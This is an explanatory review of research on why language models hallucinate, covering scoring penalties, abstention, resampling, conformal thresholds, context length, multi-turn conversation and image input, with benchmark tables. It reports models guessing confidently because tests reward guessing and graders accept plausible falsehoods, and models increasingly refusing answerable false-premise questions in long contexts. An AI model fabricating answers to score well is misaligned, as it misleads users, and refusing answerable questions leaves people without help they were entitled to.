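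On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is

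*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. If the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right, answering is therefore worthwhile only when that confidence exceeds *t*.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

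The US college admission test, the SAT, used the quarter-point penalty until 2016. With five options per question, a blind guess had exactly a 20% chance of being right and gained nothing on average. The one-point penalty is the one in AA-Omniscience's net score. (The 2025 paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.)

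Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't tell whether it is answering a pub quiz question or checking a drug dose, which call for different levels of caution. They also want the widely used tests to adopt the penalties, because developers give much less attention to specialized hallucination tests.

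### Objections to the two arguments

The bound limits calibrated models, so it doesn't prove that a chatbot must hallucinate. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure is not calibrated in this sense, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that combines a database of answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and its δ is so large that the bound allows an error rate of zero. Real chatbots also become less calibrated after pretraining. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred responses) and worse calibration after it.

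The theory therefore gives no lower bound on the hallucination rate of a model that may abstain. It also doesn't determine how many correct answers the model would have to give up to reach a low rate. Adding more "I don't know" examples to the training text would not be enough on its own, because a calibrated model would match the overall frequency of abstention and still make up an answer the rest of the time.

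In the 2026 blog post *Paper close reading*, the writer, who had read only as far as the paper's introduction, doubts that random facts are the main cause of hallucination. The post's example is a chatbot that solves a quadratic equation but gets a sign wrong in the last line, a reasoning error that has little to do with missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues do allow for other causes, including false statements in the training text and models that represent a problem badly. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly answered 1.

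Invented references are harder to fit into the theory. Books and articles usually appear many times online, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That may be right, but it means the singleton rate doesn't predict one of the most familiar kinds of hallucination.

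The blog post also discusses why leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their scores on right-or-wrong tests keep rising. One explanation is that learning more facts improves both. Another is that developers sometimes accept a lower test score to reduce hallucinations, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Test scoring is one of several influences on how often models hallucinate.

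A second pressure to guess comes from the people and models that grade responses during training. They can't check everything, so they may reward a plausible falsehood over an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues mention that AI graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, but they assume correct grading in their analysis of incentives. A penalty for wrong answers would not solve this problem, because graders can penalize only the errors they catch.

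The largest gap in the incentive argument is that Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their proposed scoring. They show that current tests reward guessing, which is hard to dispute, but they don't show how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed.

### Which questions provoke guessing

Guessing is clearest when models are asked about rare facts. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. Models seldom make such errors about Einstein's birthday, which their training text repeats many times.

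Models also sometimes answer questions that rest on a false premise. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and had people grade the responses. The graders did not count "I don't know" or a cautious answer as a hallucination. One question was when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, although it was never under colonial rule. Another was whether one may fast on the 10th of Muharram if it coincides with Eid. The two can't fall on the same day, but some models answered without pointing this out.

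Alansari and Luqman found that false premises and confusing wording tripped up every model, while plain knowledge questions generally caused the fewest hallucinations. They also labeled each question by whether its wording was meant to mislead and whether it concerned Arabic culture. The published totals make it possible to compare each group with the remaining questions:

| Factual hallucination rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3 235B |
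|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading wording | 31% | 35% | 54% |
| All other questions | 21% | 32% | 64% |
| Arabic culture | 33% | 45% | 77% |
| All other questions | 20% | 26% | 49% |

Four of the 17 models, including Qwen3 235B, hallucinated less on misleading questions than on the full set, although the paper describes misleading questions as consistently worse. Cultural questions raised the rate for 16 of the 17. This fits the idea that models guess most where they have little training text, but many of the cultural questions are also misleading, so the two effects overlap.

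These rates are much higher than a user would see on ordinary Arabic questions. Alansari and Luqman tested the same 17 models on 1,153 questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more similar questions. The "other" questions in the table are therefore hard too, which may be why misleading wording made so little difference to some models.

Questions about invented people, products and places combine both problems, because they presuppose something that doesn't exist and the training text has nothing about it. *HalluScore* includes a question about the release date of the iPhone 9, which Apple never sold, but it has no separate category for invented things and so reports no hallucination rate for them.

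### Giving a model permission to abstain

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may say it doesn't know. *Paper close reading* asked DeepSeek's chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, using the 2025 paper's wording, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The chatbot invented a date three times in a row. When the prompt explicitly allowed it to say that it didn't know, it did so, with and without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 abstained even with the original wording. This was a quick check on one question, but it agrees with the larger test by Kim and colleagues, in which a similar instruction turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty.

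The opposite instruction shows how much abstention can matter. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to always make its best guess:

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

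Abstaining reduced GPT-5-mini's correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, so it avoided nearly ten errors for each correct answer lost. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining rather than to being less able to answer the questions.

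Stating the scoring rule has a smaller effect on larger models. Kalai and colleagues told four of them that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. The net score rose from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4 and from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

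### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also build the penalty into training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) proposes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative amount for an error. A model that learned to maximize this reward would abstain whenever its chance of being right fell below the threshold *t*, so it would need an internal estimate of that chance. OpenAI argues that making this estimate can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

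Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 points fewer wrong answers and 2 points fewer correct ones, which suggests what a more cautious model can achieve. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention. Teaching a model the missing facts isn't a safe substitute for such a reward. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and raised it later.

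### Withholding answers that change

If a model names two different winners when asked twice who won a prize, at least one answer is wrong and both are probably guesses. Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to detect errors, and Kalai and colleagues used it to decide when a model should decline to answer. In their experiment, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then compares its answers. The user gets the first answer if the two agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

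The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
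| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

Three of the four models made about a third as many errors as before, but their share of correct answers fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, and each question took three calls to the model. Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two errors for each correct answer it lost, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

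Resampling can't catch an error that the model repeats. Even after the check, a quarter of GPT-5's answers and more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's were wrong. Asking more than twice would catch some of these errors, but a model that has learned a common misconception will give the same false answer every time.

Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as evidence for open rubrics, because resampling lowered accuracy in the ordinary test but improved every model's score when they stated the penalty, even when it was zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they changed the procedure for that case. The model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so abstaining could no longer lower its accuracy.

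### Setting the threshold with conformal methods

Developers who use resampling must also decide how much agreement between samples to require before the model answers. Conformal methods set this threshold using questions with known answers, so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a level the developer chooses. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2024.

Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of questions to receive a wrong answer. The developer takes 999 questions with known answers, has the model answer each one ten times, and records how many of the ten agree with the first. The results might look like this:

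| Agreement required | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 640 | 90 | 269 |
| 7 of 10 | 590 | 62 | 347 |
| 8 of 10 | 550 | 47 | 402 |
| 9 of 10 | 480 | 30 | 489 |

The developer adds one to the number of wrong answers, in case the model also gets the next question wrong, and divides by 1,000. The lowest threshold that gives 5% or less is 8 of 10, which gives 48/1,000, or 4.8%. If the next question comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, and its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most 5%. This limit holds for any model and any measure of confidence, though a poor measure makes the system abstain more often.

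The guarantee covers only the overall error rate. In this example, 47 of the 597 answers that users receive, or about 8%, are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the system could be wrong on 1% of geography questions and 20% of medical ones and still meet the target. Very low targets require many labeled questions. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999, even if the system makes no errors on them.

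The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold set on trivia may fail when users ask about drug interactions, and one set in English may fail in Arabic. A new version of the model can also break the guarantee, because the same level of agreement may no longer correspond to the same chance of being right. The developer then has to label new questions and choose the threshold again.

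## Do models hallucinate less when the context is short?

Most models make more errors as the context grows, so an abstention threshold that works on short documents may fail on long ones. The extra text can come from the documents, the conversation or the model's own answer. The evidence is best for documents, where most models invent more facts as the length increases. But experiments that add only irrelevant text usually find a much smaller effect, so part of the increase probably comes from what the extra text contains.

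### Why length could matter

When a model produces a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the result. The weights add up to 1, so everything in the context competes for them. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight of the relevant passage as

*a* = e<sup>*s*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*</sup> + the sum of e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup> over all other tokens)

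where *s* is the passage's attention score and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of another token. Suppose e<sup>*s*</sup> is 1,000 for the passage, while an irrelevant token contributes 0.01. Adding 30,000 irrelevant tokens lowers the passage's weight from 100% to 1,000/1,300, or 77%. A single rival passage that scores as high as the relevant one lowers it to 50%.

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper cited in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), found that models from six families retrieved information best from the beginning or end of the context and worst from the middle. A longer context puts more text in the middle, where retrieval was worst.

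In a conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in the context, including the wrong ones. According to *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that models treat their earlier errors as true and fail to correct them. In *TurnWise* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversation, models' scores changed when a weaker model had written the earlier replies.

### How RIKER tests for invented facts

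To find out whether a model invents facts about a set of documents, a tester has to know everything the documents contain. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, solves this by writing the facts first and the documents afterwards. The method, called RIKER, works as follows:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, and with the relationships between them.
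2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can close a lease, report on it and receive an evaluation, so the documents agree with one another.
3. The program writes questions from the database. Some need one document ("What is the monthly rent?") and others need many ("How many leases does this landlord have?").
4. It adds probes that the documents can't answer. A probe may ask about a person who appears nowhere, or about the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The right response is "Unknown" or "N/A".
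5. A scoring program compares each response with the database, so the test needs no human or AI grader.

The fabrication rate is the share of probes the model gets wrong, usually by inventing an answer. People who mostly ask questions their documents can answer would see invented facts less often than this rate implies.

Roig tested 33 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, GLM-4.6, fabricated answers to 10.2% of the probes when given 32K tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), 22.9% at 128K and 78.6% at 200K, although it nominally supports all three lengths.

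### The 172-billion-token study

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 35 open-weight models, four temperatures, chips from three manufacturers and eight runs of each configuration. The models processed about 172 billion tokens in total.

| Length of documents | Models tested | Models below 10% fabrication | Lowest rate |
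|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 35 | 7 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 128K tokens | 26 | 5 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 200K tokens | 11 | 0 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) |

The median model at 32K fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes.

The last row exaggerates the effect of length. Many models don't support 200K tokens, and five of the seven best models at 32K, including GLM 4.5, did not run at that length. Comparing each model with itself gives a better estimate. Of the 26 models that ran at both 32K and 128K, 19 fabricated more at 128K and 7 fabricated less, with a median increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models that ran at 200K fabricated more there than at 32K, with a median increase of about 10 points. The individual models differ widely:

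| Fabrication rate | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Next hallucinated at nearly the same rate at 128K tokens of context as at 32K. Three weak models, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B, hallucinated less at 128K, but Roig notes that they also became worse at finding facts that were in the documents. GLM 4.7's hallucination rate fell at 128K and then rose sharply at 200K, so tests that stopped at 128K would have missed the increase.

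These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model's lowest rate at each length across all the temperatures and chips tested. A developer who hasn't run the same tests wouldn't know which temperature to choose, though choosing another often raises the rate only slightly. At 200K, for example, Qwen3 Next had a rate of 11.2% at the temperature that gave it the best overall accuracy.

Fabrication rates depended more on the model than on context length. GLM 4.5 fabricated less at 128K than any other model did at 32K. How well a model found facts was also a poor predictor of how often it fabricated. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the probes and Llama 3.1 70B to 50%.

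RIKER can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar documents, because it lengthens the context by adding leases, reports and evaluations. In the 2025 study, the number of documents rose from 110 at 32K tokens to 637 at 200K. At the longer length, a model looking for one tenant's deposit had many more deposits to confuse it with.

### Why Qwen3 Next looks so different in the two studies

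In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 40.9% of the probes at 32K, 9.6% at 128K and 15.2% at 200K. It appeared to improve greatly with longer documents, whereas in the 2026 study it got slightly worse.

The 40.9% comes from only about 11 probes among the 110 questions at 32K. The model answered each probe eight times, so 40.9% corresponds to 36 wrong answers out of 88, but repeating a question gives little information about how a model handles other questions. Roig also attributes the odd result to the small number of probes.

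In a follow-up with 600 probes, Qwen3 Next had a rate of 19.9%. These tests used 128K tokens of documents according to the paper's text, but 32K according to its table. The table is probably right, since the total input works out to about 27,500 tokens per question.

That leaves a gap between 19.9% and the 7.0% of the 2026 study. Part of it may arise because the 2026 study reported the best result from four temperatures, while the 2025 study used only one, but temperature usually changed scores by only a few points. Among other models, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 17.3% in the follow-up to 6.4% in the 2026 study, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 38.8% to 49.5%. The 2026 study also used a larger set of questions, and the choice of questions may explain much of the difference. It is therefore safer to compare context lengths within one study than across the two.

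### Does a lower temperature help?

Developers often set the temperature to zero, hoping for fewer errors. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, context length and chip. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%). It gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42, and a higher temperature did in the other 48.

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the comparison is between temperature zero and the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first only about a quarter of the time. It came first in 47% of cases, which is weak evidence in favor of zero.

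Temperature 0 has a clearer disadvantage with long documents, because a model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck repeating itself. With 200K tokens of context, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of responses at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1. With 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did it in 14% of responses at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. Developers should count these endless responses separately from hallucinations, because they are a different kind of failure.

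### Closed models and contexts of up to 512K tokens

Eliav tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two open-weight Qwen models. The test documents came from the Book of Veyra, a computer-generated catalog of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. Eliav presented the same facts as plain text, prose, a table or markdown (text with simple formatting marks), at lengths from 2K to 512K tokens. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could accept more than 128K tokens.

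Recall questions asked for a fact in the text, such as the name of a system's star. Every model answered at least 98% of them correctly in every format up to 64K tokens. At 128K, Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly with plain text and 82% to 87% with the other formats. The plain-text version was also the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table, so a higher token count can't explain its lower score. At 512K, Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, depending on the format, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 93% and 100%.

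Absent-fact questions asked for a fact that the text never stated about an entity. No model invented an answer in 5,760 responses. This contrasts sharply with Roig's results, and the difference isn't simply between closed and open models, since the Qwen models, which are open, didn't invent anything either. But the responses came from only about 120 different questions, repeated across models and formats, and a model that declined to answer every question would also have had a perfect score.

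False-premise questions stated a wrong value and asked the model to confirm it. For example, one said that the star of Flasb was 500 thousand kilometers wide, when the text gave 412 thousand. Models rarely agreed with the false value, and the highest rate for any model, format and length was 8.3%, or 5 responses out of 60. Instead, they increasingly declined to answer, although the correct value was in the text:

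| Declined to answer a false-premise question | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |

Eliav also asked the models the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals still rose as the context grew. So for these models, a longer context mainly made answers less useful. It also caused some hallucinations, which the zero for absent facts doesn't count. With markdown at 512K, Sonnet 5 missed a third of the recall questions. About three-quarters of those misses were refusals, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 8% of all the recall questions.

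The three closed models predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the lengths at which they begin to fail may not apply to the newest models.

### Adding text without changing the evidence

A tester can isolate the effect of length by keeping the evidence the same and changing only the text around it. Liu did this with five small open models. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. The rest of the context was either neutral filler, such as random words, or sentences of the same form that gave codes for other things or, in some cases, a different code for the river.

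Neutral filler had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% accuracy or better up to 32K tokens, and three of the other four models did similarly well up to 4K. But when the filler was replaced with competing sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11% to 21% at 8K tokens and above. Nearly all the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of about 2,000 tokens, one such sentence cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter of what it was with no added text, and two cut it to about a tenth.

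But nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code, so a careful person who read that the river's code was both 4821 and 7310 couldn't know which to give. The experiment is therefore a better test of how models handle contradictory documents than of how easily they lose track of clear evidence. A real-world equivalent is a folder with two versions of the same contract, where the best response would be to point out the conflict.

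Liu's result also bears on a dispute about whether length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the gap they left, and accuracy still fell. Liu found that hiding neutral filler in this way lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32K tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The gap may have caused the drop, because such gaps are rare in training. Length may still matter for harder questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, though neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

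*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that neutral filler had little effect. When models worked through many short items in one prompt, padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens hardly changed their success rate.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while accuracy on individual questions changes substantially. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before ordinary test questions, with the models' reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, the closed-book test, fell by only 0.9 points from 50%, but it fell by 11 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, even after a correction for normal variation between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 points overall and by 27 on its worst-affected tenth. The averages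 moved so little because accuracy rose on other questions.

Zhang and colleagues found that as few as ten made-up tokens could change some answers on another test. On the SimpleQA questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed most, they found that nearly all the errors were false facts. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model hallucinate on a question it usually gets right, even if its overall hallucination rate stays the same.

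### Longer conversations

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 414 tasks both in a single message and spread over several. The tasks covered math, programming, database queries and using software tools. In one task, the user buys four bags, considers buying two, and then either changes the order or keeps it at four.

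| How the user presented the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| Several messages | 55.4% |
| Several messages, with two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Several messages, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Several messages, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Models often acted on a change even after it was rejected. Part of this problem comes from the content rather than the number of turns, because a rejected change also lowered accuracy to 84.2% when the whole exchange was in one message. A rejected change leaves two competing values in the context, as Liu's rival codes do.

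Chen and colleagues measured failed tasks, not hallucinations. The drop from 92% to 55% also may not apply to other kinds of conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 97% to 88% on programming, but from 94% to 42% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on those queries, which suggests some feature of the test made the same tasks hard for all of them.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, comes closer to measuring hallucination because it also measured abstention. It presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this made models less likely to answer correctly and less likely to keep abstaining when the user suggested a wrong answer. Models that had first abstained switched to wrong suggestions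 about as often as to right ones. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, also found that the hallucination rate varies by turn.

Splitting a task can also reduce hallucination. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested open models on pairs of words, dividing the task into a chain of turns cut the odds of a hallucination about the supplied words to about a sixth. Small planned steps may keep the model's attention on the right input, whereas a user who reveals requirements gradually gives it time to make wrong assumptions. That would explain why the results differ, but none of these studies tested it directly.

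### Longer answers

Longer answers usually contain more claims, which raises the response-level rate. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) looked for another cause in image descriptions, where hallucinations tend to appear late. The researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, or described part of it in the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases hallucinations appeared earlier, so the length of the answer wasn't the only cause. A model may start inventing details when it runs out of things to describe. If the same is true of text, asking for a two-page summary of a one-page memo would be riskier than asking for a paragraph.

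### Is there a safe length?

The data don't show a single context length below which models are safe from hallucination. For the 11 models that ran at all three lengths in Roig's 2026 study, the median increase in fabrication was about 4 points from 32K to 128K and 6 points from 128K to 200K. This somewhat steeper rise combines models that got worse gradually, such as Qwen3 Next, with models that got worse abruptly, such as GLM 4.6. Three lengths are also too few to show where an abrupt increase begins.

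Eliav tested six lengths and found that recall stayed almost flat up to 64K, but Haiku 4.5 was refusing most false-premise questions by 64K. The same model can therefore have different limits for different kinds of question. Liu found a threshold in attention instead of length. Qwen2.5-1.5B made few errors until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 35%, then its performance dropped sharply. A few contradictory sentences could push the share that low in a short context, but thousands of neutral tokens did not.

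### When a shorter context does harm

Cutting the context helps only if the needed evidence stays in. Suppose a developer cuts a 200K-token folder to 32K and removes the relevant passage for 20 out of every 100 questions. Those questions now resemble Roig's probes, because the documents don't contain the answers. At the best-case rates for 32K, Qwen3 Next would invent answers to one or two of the 20, and Llama 3.1 70B to about ten. Both models would also lose the chance to answer any of the 20 correctly.

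Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before shortening anything else. But this requires knowing which version of a document is current. If a program keeps the original lease and deletes the amendment that raised the rent, the model will report the old rent, and nothing in the context will suggest that it is wrong.

Context is hardest to shorten for questions that draw on many documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these questions correctly at 32K tokens, but only 61% at 200K. But if shortening the context removes half of a landlord's leases, a model can't count them all, and it may give the lower number without any sign of doubt. Roig suggests querying each document separately and then combining the results, which keeps each context short without losing evidence.

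## Do models hallucinate less when the input is text only?

Text-only input prevents errors that come from misreading images. How much this lowers the hallucination rate depends on what the image would have shown. Some leading models work almost as well from an image of printed text as from the text itself, but all of them are less reliable with photographs. When the evidence is in a chart or a scanned page, converting it to text can also introduce hallucinations.

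### How an image becomes tokens

A model that accepts images contains a vision encoder, a network that cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the model uses for words. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots 875 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Its encoder cuts each screenshot into 3,500 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merges every four neighbors, which leaves about 875 tokens. Halving the width and height cuts the number of tokens to about a quarter, but if this erases a decimal point, the model can't recover it from the image.

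The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts any claim that the image doesn't support as a hallucination. That includes objects that aren't there, wrong descriptions, wrong counts, misread text and unfounded detail. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photo shows an ordinary tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is not if the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background.

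### Seeing what ought to be there

Models often report what a picture usually contains. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from an object in a photograph, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each of the 452 edited photos had an unedited original as a control. The table shows four of the models:

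| | Correct on originals | Correct on edited photos | Called the missing part "clearly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 35.6% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.1% |
| Three human annotators | 100% | 97.6% | 0% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the team kept only photos that most of the annotators judged correctly. But the models could clearly recognize the parts, since they found nearly all of them in the original photos. Telling the models that an object detector had not found the part reduced every model's errors, but 44% to 85% of the errors remained.

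In one open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations separated edited photos from originals better than the model's own answers did. The activations may therefore contain information that a part is missing even when the model answers that it is present. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also have picked up traces of the editing.

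Expectation may also explain the late errors in long image descriptions. The cropping experiment in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* suggested that models start inventing objects when they run out of real ones to describe. The researchers also had models describe each image in response to five different prompts, and about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in at least two of the five responses. Random errors would rarely recur like this. The models' attention was concentrated on one region of the image when they named a real object and scattered when they invented one.

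That study used 500 images and three models that are several generations old. The cropping experiment also measured where hallucinations appeared in a response, not how many there were.

### The same content as text and as an image

None of these results shows how much better the models would do with text. Nor does comparing a text benchmark with a visual one, because the questions differ, as they do between the text and Multimodal parts of FACTS. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also points out that scores on visual benchmarks mix perception with language skills, prior knowledge and reasoning. A fairer test gives the model the same content in text and visual form.

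In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven sets of questions, giving each question both as text and as an image. The images mostly showed the question printed in black on white. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with 1,500 questions, about two-thirds of which came with a separate picture in both the text and image versions.

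| Material | Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions (Sun) | GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Grade-school math (Sun) | GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Grade-school math (Sun) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| Pages of research papers (Sun) | GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% |
| VISTA-Bench, all questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| VISTA-Bench, all questions | GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% |

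Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower on the math problems when they were given as images instead of text because it skipped the working. Its average response fell from 617 characters to 32. It could still read the problems, since it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcript. After Sun and colleagues trained it on solutions it had written for the text versions, its score on images rose to 92.7%.

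GPT-5.2's results depend heavily on the test. It lost 13 points on the VISTA-Bench questions without a separate picture, which come from MMLU, but Sun's team found a loss of only 1.4 points on MMLU. The two teams used different layouts and prompts, and in Sun's experiments changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 38 points, with imitation handwriting doing the most harm. Sun's team suggests that the large gain on research papers may come from the many real PDF pages in models' training data. It may also come from the choice of pages, since the team turned only the relevant ones into images.

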